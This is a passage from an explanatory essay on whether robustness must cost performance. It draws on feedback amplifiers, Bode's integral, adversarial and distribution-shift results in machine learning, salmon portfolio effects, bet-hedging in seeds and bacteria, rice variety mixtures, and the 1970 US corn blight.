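The claim is also hard to test, because Hamant does not say how much robustness or efficiency counts as high. System B keeps 92% of its score when conditions change and gives up six points to do so, and whether it refutes him depends on the thresholds one chooses. His article is an editorial in a journal he edits and, as it states, contains no data of its own. He cites earlier work on ecosystems and biophysics, and adds that systems engineering is "crystal clear" on the point. Engineers do have exact results about how much performance must be given up for robustness, but these are more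 complicated than he suggests.

### What feedback costs an amplifier

In the 1920s, telephone companies needed amplifiers to carry calls across the United States. An amplifier multiplies a signal by a factor called its gain. The gain of the vacuum tubes then in use drifted so much that somebody had to adjust them every hour. In 1927 Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Labs, realised he could steady the output by feeding part of it back to oppose the input. *An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness* (Khammash, 2016) explains why this works.

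Let A be the gain of the amplifier on its own, u the input and y the output. The feedback circuit subtracts βy from the input before amplifying it, so y = A(u − βy). With an input of 1, this gives

y = A / (1 + Aβ)

When Aβ is much larger than 1, the output is very close to 1/β, and A hardly affects it. Two resistors set β, and 1/β equals 1 + R₂/R₁.

Khammash measures sensitivity as the relative change in the output divided by the relative change in the parameter that caused it. For a common type of feedback amplifier, the sensitivity to the parameters that determine A is almost zero, while the sensitivity to R₁ is about −0.91 and to R₂ about 0.91. Those values imply that R₂ is about ten times R₁. If A then fell from 100,000 to 50,000, the output would fall from 10.9988 to 10.9976, or about 0.01%, whereas without feedback it would fall by half. But if R₂ is 1% too large, the output rises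 by 0.91%.

The feedback has moved the fragility from the amplifier to the resistors. This is an improvement because precise resistors are much easier to make than precise high-gain amplifiers, and they keep their values in use. The user can also set the gain by choosing the resistors, which would be impossible if the output were robust to every part of the circuit.

Black gave up gain for this, since in the example it falls from 100,000 to 11. But gain was easy for him to get, and he badly needed low distortion. Whether he lost performance depends on what one means by the word. The feedback amplifier is far worse when measured by raw gain, but much better at carrying a telephone call without distortion.

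Cells make a similar trade when a protein suppresses its own gene. In Khammash's model, this feedback reduces the sensitivity of the protein level to the protein's production rate from 1 to about 0.22. It also makes the protein level sensitive, with a value of about 2, to the number of protein molecules that must join together to suppress the gene. Production rates vary between cells, but the number of molecules required depends on the protein's chemistry and is unlikely to change much.

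### Bode's integral

The amplifier example concerns a steady output. When disturbances vary over time, feedback has a further drawback, because it can increase the effect of some of them. Engineers treat a varying disturbance as a mixture of slow and fast oscillations. Feedback multiplies the effect of each oscillation by the size, at that frequency, of the sensitivity function S = 1/(1 + L), where L is the amplification that a signal undergoes on one trip around the loop. If the size of S is 0.1, feedback reduces the oscillation's effect to a tenth, and if it is 2, feedback doubles the effect.

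In the 1940s, Hendrik Bode, another Bell Labs engineer, published a limit on how small S can be. In its simplest form, it is

∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0

where ω is the frequency. The logarithm is negative where feedback helps and positive where it does harm, so over all frequencies the two must cancel. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing the surface down in one place raises it in another.

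*Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) sets out the conditions. The system must be linear, and its properties must not change with time. It must be stable both with and without feedback, and the loop's response must die away fast enough at high frequencies (the loop transfer function L must have at least two more poles than zeros). Many machines have such a response. *Principles of feedback design* (Chen) gives the example of motors, which commonly take a force as input and produce a position.

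Suppose a controller cuts disturbances to a tenth at every frequency up to 1 radian per second. This contributes −2.3 to the integral, since the natural logarithm of 0.1 is about −2.3, and amplification at higher frequencies must offset it. Disturbances there become ten times as large if the amplification is spread evenly between 1 and 2 radians per second, but only 26% larger if it is spread evenly between 1 and 11.

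An engineer can rarely escape the limit by spreading the harm so thinly that nobody notices. Stein (2003), in the published version of a 1989 lecture, compares a control engineer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt but never get rid of it. He explains that spreading the harm thinly requires the loop to behave exactly as designed over a very wide range of frequencies. Real hardware becomes unpredictable above a certain frequency, so all the harm has to fit below it.

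Unstable systems are harder to control because the integral of their log sensitivity over frequency is positive. It equals π times the sum of the rates at which deviations would grow without control. Stein's example is balancing a stick on one's hand. Deviations grow at a rate of √(g/L), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L here is the length of the stick, so short sticks fall faster. If the person can respond reliably only up to a frequency Ω, the sensitivity must reach at least e^(π√(g/L)/Ω) somewhere in that range, however skilled the person is. Stein puts Ω at 10 to 15 radians per second. At 12 radians per second, the lowest achievable peak is about 2.3 for a one-metre stick, 5.2 for 25 centimetres and 13 for 10 centimetres.

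### What Bode's theorem does not cover

Bode's integral limits how a system can divide its robustness between disturbances of different frequencies. It does not measure the controller's cost, energy use or output, so it does not show that robustness and efficiency generally conflict. It also gives every frequency equal weight, although disturbances are much more common at some frequencies than at others. A good designer puts the unavoidable amplification at frequencies where disturbances are rare. Khammash describes an experiment in which researchers exposed yeast to salt stress that rose and fell at different rates. The cells coped with the gradual increases found in nature, but at one rate of oscillation their growth almost stopped. This weakness does the yeast little harm as long as nothing in its surroundings oscillates at that rate.

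The total also depends on the structure of the system. The X-29, an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings, was unstable without computer control. Khammash recounts that several design teams failed to find a controller that met the required stability margins. The authorities let the aircraft fly only after relaxing the specification. No controller could have met the original margins with that airframe, but a more stable airframe would have made them much easier to meet.

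Cells can also change the total. *Frequency Domain Properties and Fundamental Limits of Buffer-Feedback Regulation in Biochemical Systems* (2018) proves that buffering, in which a reserve takes up or releases a molecule as its concentration changes, lowers Bode's integral. Emami-Naeini and de Roover give an example of a simple loop whose response falls too slowly with increasing frequency to meet the conditions of Bode's theorem. Its integral is −π/2, so across all frequencies, feedback reduces disturbances more than it amplifies them.

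In Lander, Gokoffski and colleagues' *Cell Lineages and the Logic of Proliferative Control* (2009), how much function a tissue must give up to recover quickly depends on where the feedback acts. They modelled the lining of a mouse's nose, in which progenitor cells, which do not detect smells, divide to replace neurons that die. If the neurons regulate how fast the progenitors divide, the tissue can recover from an injury up to about 3.2 times as fast as without feedback when progenitors may make up at most half of it, and up to about 2.6 times as fast when they may make up at most a tenth. If the neurons instead regulate the share of new cells that remain progenitors, the simulated tissue recovers quickly while keeping few of them.

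### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which Freiesleben and Grote cite against universal robustness, also seem to make a trade-off inevitable. David Wolpert published a version for machine learning in 1996, and he and William Macready published one for optimisation in 1997. For example, suppose there are only four possible inputs, the answer to each is yes or no, and an algorithm is given the answers to three. Two complete sets of answers fit those three, one with a yes for the fourth input and one with a no. Whatever the algorithm predicts for the fourth input, it is right for one set and wrong for the other.

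The same holds for any number of inputs. If every possible problem counts equally, all learning algorithms have the same average accuracy on inputs they have not seen. An algorithm that is more accurate than another on some problems must therefore be less accurate by the same total amount on the rest.

But nearly all of those possible problems have no pattern, like a list of answers chosen by tossing a coin. An algorithm could beat its rival on every problem that people care about and lose only on these. So although the theorems rule out a method that is best at everything, they don't show that a system must lose performance to work with five makes of X-ray machine instead of one.

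### Measured trade-offs

Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, prove a more specific trade-off. They consider networks of connected units, such as species in an ecosystem or groups of neurons, in which each unit changes at a rate that depends linearly on the others. They define r as the size of the smallest change in the connections that would make the network unstable, so a small r means a fragile network. Responsiveness measures how strongly the network reacts to inputs, on average over all its possible directions of movement. If the network is symmetric, meaning that any two units influence each other equally, then

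responsiveness ≤ (n_c / n) · 1/(2r)

where n is the number of units and n_c is the number that receive inputs directly.

A single unit shows why. Let x′ = −ax + u, so that x returns to zero at the rate a after the input u has pushed it away. Its responsiveness is the integral of e^(−2at) over all future time, which is 1/(2a). If a is 1, the responsiveness is 0.5, and the connection would have to change by 1 to remove the unit's tendency to return. If a is 0.1, the responsiveness is 5, but a change of 0.1 is enough. The more slowly a unit returns, the longer it retains the effect of each push, which makes it more responsive but also closer to not returning at all.

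The inequality sets an upper limit on responsiveness, so a network can be both fragile and unresponsive. Giving more units a direct input raises the limit without making the network more fragile. Asymmetric networks have a higher limit, which depends on how asymmetric they are. Pasqualetti and colleagues also simulated simplified ecosystems, neural networks and lines of traffic. For example, when an algorithm adjusted the relations between species to increase their total abundance, the ecosystem became more responsive but more fragile.

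These results apply to systems that should respond strongly. Responsiveness here includes responses to noise as well as to useful signals, so a designer who wants a power grid to hold a steady frequency would prefer less of it. For such a system, the inequality creates no conflict between robustness and performance.

An experiment on yeast found a trade-off in some traits but not in others. Trivellin, Rugbjerg and Olsson (2023), in *Performance and robustness analysis reveals phenotypic trade-offs in yeast*, grew 24 strains in 29 conditions that imitated the production of ethanol from plant waste, with various sugars, acids and other chemicals. They measured five traits, which gave more than 10,000 data points. A strain's performance on a trait was its average over the conditions, and its robustness was

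R = −(σ² / x̄) / m

Here σ² is the variance of the trait across the conditions, x̄ is the strain's average and m is the average of all the strains. R would be zero for a strain that never varied, and it is negative for the others.

For ethanol yield, biomass yield and final cell dry weight, strains that performed better were less robust, with correlations between −0.8 and −0.6. For maximum growth rate, the better strains were also more robust, and for the lag phase, the delay before growth begins, there was no significant correlation. Trivellin and colleagues therefore reject the view that robustness and performance always conflict. They suggest that natural selection has favoured fast growth in many environments but has done little to favour high yields. One industrial strain, Ethanol Red, performed outstandingly on four of the five traits and was among the most robust.

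The negative correlations probably overstate the conflict between robustness and performance, because R is biased towards low-performing strains. Suppose one strain yields 10, 20 and 30 in three conditions and another yields 1, 2 and 3. Both vary by the same proportion, but σ²/x̄ is 5 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the weaker strain counts as ten times as robust. Kitano's measure would rate them equally. Trivellin and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that a strain with consistently poor results appears robust. The result for growth rate is more impressive given this bias, because faster-growing strains still came out as more robust.

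### Survival of the flattest

Evolution can favour robustness even when it lowers performance, if disturbances are frequent enough. Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001) demonstrated this in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest*, using small computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors that act as mutations. They evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the most common program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its high-mutation counterpart.

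They then made the programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. The faster program won at low rates, but at high enough rates the slower one won in every pair. Biologists often picture fitness as a landscape in which each location is a genetic sequence and its height is how fast that sequence reproduces. The faster programs were on high, steep peaks, where most mutations greatly reduced fitness, while the slower ones were on lower, flatter ground.

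A simplified calculation shows how a higher mutation rate can favour a slower but more robust program. Suppose that the fast program makes 1.5 copies for each copy the slow one makes, that 80% of mutations destroy a fast program, and that 40% destroy a slow one. With an average of U mutations per copy, the numbers of working copies are proportional to 1.5 · e^(−0.8U) for the fast program and e^(−0.4U) for the slow one. At half a mutation per copy, these are about 1.01 and 0.82, so the fast program produces more working copies. At two mutations per copy, they are about 0.30 and 0.45, so the slow program produces more. The two are equal at just over one mutation per copy.

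The slow program reproduces less well when copying is free of errors, but better under the conditions it actually faces. Its robustness therefore reduces its performance only when performance is measured without copying errors. Digital organisms allow precise experiments, but these cannot show how often mutation rates in nature are high enough for this effect to matter.

### Accuracy and adversarial robustness

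In machine learning, the dispute over whether robustness reduces performance began with adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a model answer wrongly. Training on such inputs makes models more resistant to attacks, but has usually made them less accurate on unaltered images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that better training cannot always remove this loss, and constructed a case where it is unavoidable.

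In their case, a model must decide whether an example belongs to class +1 or −1. One strong feature matches the correct class 95% of the time and has the opposite value otherwise. There are also many weak features, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean slightly above zero for one class and slightly below zero for the other. With 10,000 weak features and means of 0.03 and −0.03, each weak feature is almost useless alone, but the sign of their average gives the correct class 99.87% of the time.

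An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can change a mean from 0.03 to −0.03. The average of the weak features is then right only 0.13% of the time. A model that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, since a shift of 0.06 is too small to turn +1 into −1. When there is no attack, this robust model is nearly five points less accurate than the average of the weak features.

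No model could avoid a loss. After the attack, an example whose strong feature is right looks just like an unaltered example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong, so a model that gets one right gets the other wrong. Examples with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the data. A model with 99% accuracy on unaltered data can therefore be wrong about at most a fifth of them, so it can be right about at most a fifth of the attacked examples that resemble them. This limits its accuracy under attack to 19%.

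Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that accuracy and robustness need not conflict on real images. They measured the distances between images of different classes in several standard collections. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the closest two images from different classes were about seven times as far apart as the largest change researchers usually allow an attacker to make. Since no permitted attack could turn one image into the other, a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust. They blamed the loss of accuracy on training methods, which either let a model's output change too sharply near the data or made the model generalise badly.

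Yang and colleagues' measurements show that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on the images in those collections, but not that it would work on new ones. In Tsipras and colleagues' case, two examples will almost always differ by at least 4 on one or more of the 10,000 weak features, far more than the 0.06 the attacker needs. The examples would therefore pass Yang and colleagues' test, yet no model can be both accurate and robust on new examples.

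Later work suggests that attacks of the usual size do sometimes push an image across the boundary between classes. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a model that classified 74% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, when the best models scored nearly 100% on unaltered ones. They projected that larger models and more data would raise the figure to about 90% and no further. They estimated that people would also level off near 90%, because some attacks change an image so much that its original label no longer fits. Part of the apparent loss of accuracy therefore comes from scoring models against labels that have become wrong. The gap between 74% and 90% more likely reflects the limits of current models and training.

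### Accuracy under distribution shift

When nobody is attacking the model, robustness and accuracy usually rise together. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on ordinary test data and on data from a different source, such as wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. The models lost accuracy on the new data, but in most comparisons, those that were more accurate on the ordinary data were also more accurate on the new data. The relation was close enough to predict one accuracy from the other.

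Exceptions included some artificially degraded images and a set of tissue slides from different hospitals. The pattern also does little to help choose between models with almost the same ordinary score, such as the speech models that Ginjala and colleagues trained with different seeds.

If accuracy under a shift mostly follows ordinary accuracy, it is a poor measure of whether a technique has made a model more robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced effective robustness to separate the two. First, they fitted a curve β that predicts accuracy under a shift from ordinary accuracy, using models with no special protection. The effective robustness of a model f is then the difference between its actual accuracy and this prediction:

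ρ(f) = acc_shift(f) − β(acc_ordinary(f))

Suppose the curve predicts 65% accuracy under the shift for models with an ordinary accuracy of 80%. A model that scores 80% ordinarily and 70% under the shift has an effective robustness of five points. Another model might score 90% and 77%, exactly as the curve predicts, and so have zero effective robustness. The second model is still the better choice under both conditions because it is more accurate in each. Effective robustness measures only how a model's accuracy under the shift compares with the curve's prediction.

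Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions. Most techniques meant to improve robustness produced little or no effective robustness to natural shifts, even when they helped with artificial shifts. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, though the gains were often small. OpenAI's CLIP, a model that learned from images and their captions, later achieved much larger gains.

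In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) questioned how far the upward pattern extends. They trained models to rely on different features of the same data. On some real datasets, including the tissue slides, the models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse under the shift. They argued that earlier studies had missed such cases because of how those studies selected models. A developer who keeps only the models with the best ordinary scores could discard the ones that would do best under a shift.

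The choice of test data matters too. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) examined tests meant to reveal whether a model relies on shortcuts. A shortcut raises ordinary accuracy, so the models that rely on it most should tend to do worse than others on a test where it stops working. If models with higher ordinary accuracy still consistently score higher on the test, it probably does not disrupt any shortcut that matters. They found this pattern in most of the widely used tests, so good results on them are weak evidence that a model avoids shortcuts.

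Average accuracy can also hide the trade-off. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched the shifted data for groups of examples on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. They found such groups in widely used test sets, and some of the groups contained more than half of the shifted examples.

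Two invented models show how this can happen. The first has an ordinary accuracy of 80%, and the second 90%. The shortcut still works in 70% of the shifted examples, where the first model scores 70% and the second 85%. It fails in the other 30%, where they score 60% and 45%. Over all the shifted examples, the first model scores 67% and the second 73%, so the second appears better on both measures. But the first would be more accurate at a hospital where the shortcut fails for most patients.

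## How differences between members protect a population

Most of the systems discussed so far were single designs, such as one controller or one image classifier. A population can also be robust because its members differ, even if each member is fragile. At least four mechanisms can provide this robustness, although people often credit it to diversity in general, and a population can have one without the others. Fluctuations in different members can partly cancel out. Parents can divide their offspring between several types, so that one bad year does not ruin them all. A few members may happen to survive something that kills the rest. And a disease spreads more slowly when many of the individuals it reaches are resistant.

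### Averaging

Suppose that a fishery depends on n salmon populations of equal size. The number of fish returning to each varies from year to year with variance σ². The correlation between any two populations is ρ, which is 1 if they rise and fall together and 0 if they vary independently. Adding up the variances and covariances gives the variance of the average:

Var(mean) = (1/n²) · [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

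The part (1 − ρ)/n shrinks as the number of populations grows, but ρ stays where it is. The table gives the standard deviation of the average as a fraction of the standard deviation of a single population:

| Number of populations | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

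With 25 populations and a correlation of 0.2, adding more populations lowers the figure very little. Halving the correlation would lower it from 0.48 to 0.37, which is further than any number of extra populations could lower it. The same arithmetic applies to duplicated parts in a machine and to AI models that resemble each other. In *Performance of salmon fishery portfolios across western North America*, Griffiths, Schindler and colleagues (2014) use a more general formula that allows for populations of different sizes. They point out that spreading risk does not help against events that affect every population, such as a large shift in ocean conditions.

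The best-known measurement comes from Bristol Bay in Alaska, which supplies more than 60% of the US sockeye salmon fishery. Each fish returns to its birthplace to spawn, according to Scientific American, so the bay's rivers and lakes hold several hundred separate populations. Even fish from streams less than a mile apart can differ genetically, according to Science News' *Diversified portfolio yields benefit for salmon stocks*. *Population diversity and the portfolio effect in an exploited species* (Schindler, Hilborn and colleagues, 2010) analysed five decades of returns and found that the yearly total would have varied 2.2 times as much if the bay held one uniform population. It also estimated that the fishery would then have to close ten times as often. A press release about the study, Newswire.ca's *Nature Cover Study Provides New Standards for Reliable Fisheries*, gives the closure rates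 as once every two to three years with a uniform population and once every 25 years with the existing mix.

If the 2.2-fold reduction refers to standard deviations, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.2 between the populations. If the 300 populations were equal and independent, their total would be about 17 times less variable than a single one. This is only a rough illustration, because the real populations differ in size. Schindler and colleagues' comparison is also with a uniform population that nobody has observed.

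Populations can become more correlated even if none dies out. Moore, McClure and colleagues (2010) found in *Synchronization and portfolio performance of threatened salmon* that more than 90% of the Chinook salmon populations in the Snake River basin, in the north-western United States, became more synchronised over 40 years. Bristol Bay's sockeye showed no such trend. Griffiths and colleagues calculated that 87% of the variance in the Snake River's total came from populations rising and falling together, compared with 45% in Bristol Bay.

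Hatcheries may be part of the reason, since their output in the Snake River basin grew over the same period. *Salmon hatchery strays can demographically boost wild populations* explains that hatchery fish can stray onto wild spawning grounds, where they may reduce genetic diversity. But the Snake River has also changed in other ways, and the timing alone does not show how much the hatcheries contributed.

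Averaging also works less well when one population dominates. Eleven equal and independent populations have a combined standard deviation 0.30 times that of a single one. If one supplies 70% of the fish and the other ten supply 3% each, the ratio is 0.71. Something like this has happened on Canada's Skeena River. Price (2021), in *Portfolio simplification*, used genetic analysis of century-old fish scales to reconstruct the sockeye returns of 1913 to 1947. The number of wild sockeye is now 69% lower than it was then, and several populations have shrunk by more than 90%. People have boosted one population artificially, and its growth has offset the losses in the overall count. A manager who watched only the total would not see that the sockeye run now depends much more on that population.

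### Bet-hedging

Averaging across members steadies a population's total within each year. But growth compounds from one year to the next, so long-run growth depends on the product of the yearly growth factors, and one very bad year can undo several good ones.

For example, suppose that wet and dry years are equally likely, and that a plant can make two types of seed. Type W multiplies by 4 in a wet year and by 0.25 in a dry one, while type D multiplies by 0.5 and 2. The long-run growth factor is the square root of the wet-year factor times the dry-year factor:

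| Seeds produced | Wet year | Dry year | Arithmetic mean | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All W | 4 | 0.25 | 2.125 | 1.0 |
| All D | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| Half of each | 2.25 | 1.125 | 1.69 | 1.59 |

A population of either type alone ends up where it started. If every plant makes half its seeds of each type, the population grows about 104-fold over five wet and five dry years, although its arithmetic mean yearly growth is lower than that of W. Accepting a lower average in return for less variation over time is called bet-hedging. If w is the share of W seeds, the population multiplies by 1 + 6.125w(1 − w) over one wet and one dry year, which is highest when w is 0.5.

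The mixed strategy works by more than averaging the two types' results, because plants that do well in a wet year put half their seeds into the type that will do well in a dry one. If W plants produced only W seeds and D plants only D seeds, neither lineage would grow in the long run, and neither would a field containing both.

Cohen (1966), in *Optimizing Reproduction in a Randomly Varying Environment*, modelled a related choice. Desert annuals live for a single season, and their seeds can germinate or wait in the soil. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a germinating seed leaves ten seeds in a good year and none in a bad year, that good and bad years are equally likely, and that 90% of waiting seeds survive each year. If all the seeds germinate every year, the first bad year wipes out the population. If none germinate, the population shrinks by 10% a year. It grows fastest, by a factor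 of 1.57 a year, when about 45% of the seeds germinate.

Venable (2007), in *Bet Hedging in a Guild of Desert Annuals*, found that annual species in the Sonoran Desert whose success varied more from year to year kept a larger share of their seeds dormant, as such a model predicts. Some bacteria do something similar. Balaban, Merrin and colleagues (2004), in *Bacterial Persistence as a Phenotypic Switch*, watched individual *Escherichia coli* cells before, during and after treatment with the antibiotic ampicillin. The survivors had been growing slowly before the treatment, even though they were genetically the same as the cells that died.

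Salmon provide less direct evidence. Greene, Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Improved viability of populations with diverse life history portfolios*, studied nine sockeye populations in Bristol Bay, where fish differ in how many years they spend in fresh water and at sea. Greater variety in these timings went with slower population growth over one or two generations, but faster growth over longer periods. Growth was also steadier in the more varied populations. Bet-hedging would produce this pattern, but these are correlations, and other differences between the populations could have contributed.

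Bet-hedging depends on a forecast. The half-and-half split is right for a place where half the years are wet. If more than about 72% of years were wet, plants that made only W seeds would multiply faster in the long run than plants that divided their seeds equally. The mixture would help against a salt-water flood only if one of the types happened to tolerate salt.

### Selection from existing variation

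A population may contain variants that have never been useful. If conditions change and one of these variants happens to help its carriers tolerate the change, they survive and reproduce while other members die. This protects most directly against unforeseen conditions, because the variant does not have to be an adaptation to them.

*Replica Plating and Indirect Selection of Bacterial Mutants* (Lederberg and Lederberg, 1952) showed that such variants can exist in advance. The Lederbergs pressed velvet onto a plate covered with bacteria and then onto fresh plates containing either the antibiotic streptomycin or a virus that kills bacteria. Resistant colonies grew in the same positions on several copies of one plate, which suggested that resistant cells had already been growing at those positions on the original. The Lederbergs then took cells from the matching positions on plates without the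 drug. By repeating this, they obtained resistant bacteria whose ancestors had never been exposed to the drug.

The chance of finding a resistant member depends on the size of the population as well as its variety. If a fraction f of the members are resistant, independently of each other, a population of N contains at least one with probability

1 − (1 − f)^N

When a variant's frequency f is one in a million, the chance that at least one member carries it is about 10% in a population of 100,000, 63% in one million and almost 100% in ten million. If the variant is absent, f is zero and a larger population does not help.

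Selection can save a population without preserving its function while it recovers. If an antibiotic reduces ten million bacteria to ten, and the survivors double in each generation, the population needs about 20 generations to recover. By Freiesleben and Grote's definition, the population's survival may be robust to the antibiotic while its size is not. Because the recovered population descends from only ten cells, it may also be less varied than before, and so less protected against the next unexpected threat.

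### Slower spread

In an epidemic, differences between plants can protect even the susceptible ones. Suppose that in a uniform crop each infected plant infects three others before it dies. One infection leads to 243 new ones in the fifth round, as long as enough plants are left. If half the plants are resistant and the spores land on plants at random, each infected plant infects only 1.5 others on average, and the fifth round has about eight new infections. If three-quarters are resistant, each infected plant infects fewer than one other on average, and the disease dies out.

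Researchers and farmers in Yunnan, in south-west China, tested mixtures of rice varieties against blast, the major fungal disease of rice. They planted mixtures in all the rice fields of five townships in 1998 and ten in 1999, with plots of single varieties as controls. Zhu and colleagues (2000) report in *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* that susceptible varieties mixed with resistant ones had 94% less severe blast and yielded 89% more than the same varieties grown alone. By the end of the two years, farmers had stopped spraying fungicide.

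The 89% applies only to the susceptible varieties, and disease control may not account for all of it. According to ECHO, a network for people working in agricultural development, the researchers suggested that the tall glutinous (sticky) rice also caught more light in the mixtures. ECHO also reports that some combinations of varieties did not control blast. In *Optimizing Cultivation Patterns for Rice Blast Control*, Fang, Zhou and colleagues found that protection improved as the share of resistant hybrid rice increased. They recommended about 12 to 19 hybrid plants for each glutinous one, so that the susceptible variety would make up only 5% to 7% of the crop.

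A later trial in Sichuan suggests that mixtures have a benefit besides controlling blast. According to Rice Today, the magazine of the International Rice Research Institute, drought kept blast low there in 2001 even on susceptible plants, yet the mixtures yielded 0.5 to 1.0 tonne per hectare more than hybrid rice alone. Glutinous rice planted by itself fell over after a rainstorm, while the same rice stayed upright in the mixtures.

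### The corn blight of 1970

The United States had done the reverse with its corn. A corn plant has male flowers in the tassel at the top and female flowers on the ears. To produce hybrid seed, companies plant two inbred lines next to each other and prevent one from pollinating itself. They used to pay people to pull off its tassels. In the 1960s many companies switched to Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, a trait that stops a plant from producing working pollen. Seeds inherit the trait from the mother plant through the cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus. According to Shike's *When the Corn Died*, breeders preferred it to other sources of sterility because it did not break down in hot weather.

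By 1970, between 85% and 90% of US corn contained the Texas trait, according to Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*. The plants still varied in the genes of their nuclei, since breeders combined the trait with many different inbred lines, but nearly all of them shared one weakness. The Texas type's mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, contain a protein that certain fungal toxins attack, according to the genome database of the US Joint Genome Institute (JGI). The gene that made hybrid seed cheaper to produce also made the plants vulnerable, which nobody knew when companies adopted it.

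Southern corn leaf blight had been a minor disease in the United States until a new form of the fungus, race T, produced one of those toxins. Condon, Elliott and colleagues (2018), in *Clues to an Evolutionary Mystery*, conclude that the genes for the toxin are ancient and that the fungus probably acquired them from another species, though they could not establish how. Blight appeared on Texas-type corn in scattered fields in Illinois, Indiana and Iowa in 1969. Between February and June 1970 it spread through Florida and neighbouring states, and moist winds then carried its spores into the Corn Belt, the main growing region in the Midwest. By late August it had reached Minnesota and Ontario. In warm, damp weather it could kill a susceptible plant in 10 to 14 days.

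#### How large the loss was

Most accounts put the national loss at about 15%, but not all measure it against the same baseline. The July 1970 forecast was 83.1 bushels an acre, and the December estimate was 71.7. Bauer calls this a 15% reduction, but it is 13.7%, and some of it came from drought in the western Corn Belt. Pataky (2020), a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, says yield fell 16% from the previous year and attributes most of the fall to the fungus. Shike reports that farmers harvested only 10 to 15 bushels an acre in a few badly drained fields.

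*Blight is right* (2012), a blog post about crop diversity, describes a test in which a speaker showed an audience a graph of US corn yields without dates and asked them to find the year of the blight, which nobody could do. The drought of 1988 and the floods of 1993 lowered yields more. The post replies that weather caused those losses, while the weather in 1970 was good. That is only partly right, given the drought that Bauer describes. A reader's exchange with the blogger comes closer to the explanation, which is that the national average hides severe local losses. The blight did not affect every region equally, so geographical variety helped the average even though the crop was uniform.

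#### The recovery

Race T was still present in 1971, but the country harvested its highest yields on record. Seed companies had enough resistant or partly resistant seed in stock to plant about half the crop. Shike tells of a seed researcher whose father had planted 15 acres in Indiana with a new hybrid that lacked the Texas trait and was unaffected. It stood out so clearly in 1970 that farmers drove from all over to ask what he had done differently. People, rather than differences in survival and reproduction, were selecting from variation that already existed.

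Bauer nevertheless considers the weather the main reason the 1971 outbreak was mild. A warm, dry spring allowed early planting, and a cool, dry spell from mid-July held the fungus back. About 55% of the Corn Belt's acreage still had slight or mild infection, and he thinks a warmer, more humid summer would have made it worse. Seed companies meanwhile went back to pulling tassels, and by 1972 they had replaced the Texas type. Average yields that year were 10% above the previous record.

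#### Mistake or bad luck?

Many writers have treated the epidemic as a lesson about carelessness. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, blames "over reliance" on the Texas type and warns seed companies never to make a crop so uniform again. Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024), in *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, disagree that it resulted from a grievous error. They see the epidemic as an unusual and unlucky result of an improvement meant to help farmers, and its quick end as a success for public research.

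They have a good case for the original decision. When companies adopted the Texas type, its weakness was an unforeseen condition in the strict sense, and testing it against the blight then common in the United States would not have revealed its vulnerability to race T. The National Academies' *Genetic Vulnerability and Crop Diversity* also treats such hidden side effects as highly unpredictable.

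Bad luck is a weaker explanation for what happened from 1967 onwards. That autumn a seed producer in Wisconsin noticed strange symptoms on his corn, later traced to a different fungus, a species of *Phyllosticta*. Gayle Worf, a plant pathologist at the University of Wisconsin, tells the story in UW–Madison Plant Pathology's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025). He and a colleague grew inbred lines that were identical except for the Texas trait, and only the plants with the trait were susceptible. When he advised seed producers in the autumn of 1968 to return to normal cytoplasm for vulnerable sites, the chief distributor of inbred seed stood up and rebuked him.

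Bruns says race T was discovered in the Philippines in 1961, though Condon and colleagues call it previously unseen at the time of the epidemic. Either way, the industry had evidence two years before the epidemic that one trait, common to most of the crop, was a liability. It did not know which disease would cause large-scale damage to plants with that trait, but it could still have planted fewer of them.

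### What variation costs and when it fails

Variation lowers output when conditions are steady and one type suits them best. In the seed example, if every year were wet, the mixed strategy would multiply by 2.25 a year instead of 4. Uniform crops are also easier to harvest by machine and to process. Yunnan's farmers harvested by hand, so they could easily separate their two kinds of rice, but the National Academies warn that mixtures can cause difficulties for processors, especially those handling wheat. Mixing does not always reduce yield, though. In some trials the National Academies cite, mixed fields yielded at least as much as their component varieties did separately, and the Sichuan mixtures did better than hybrid rice alone.

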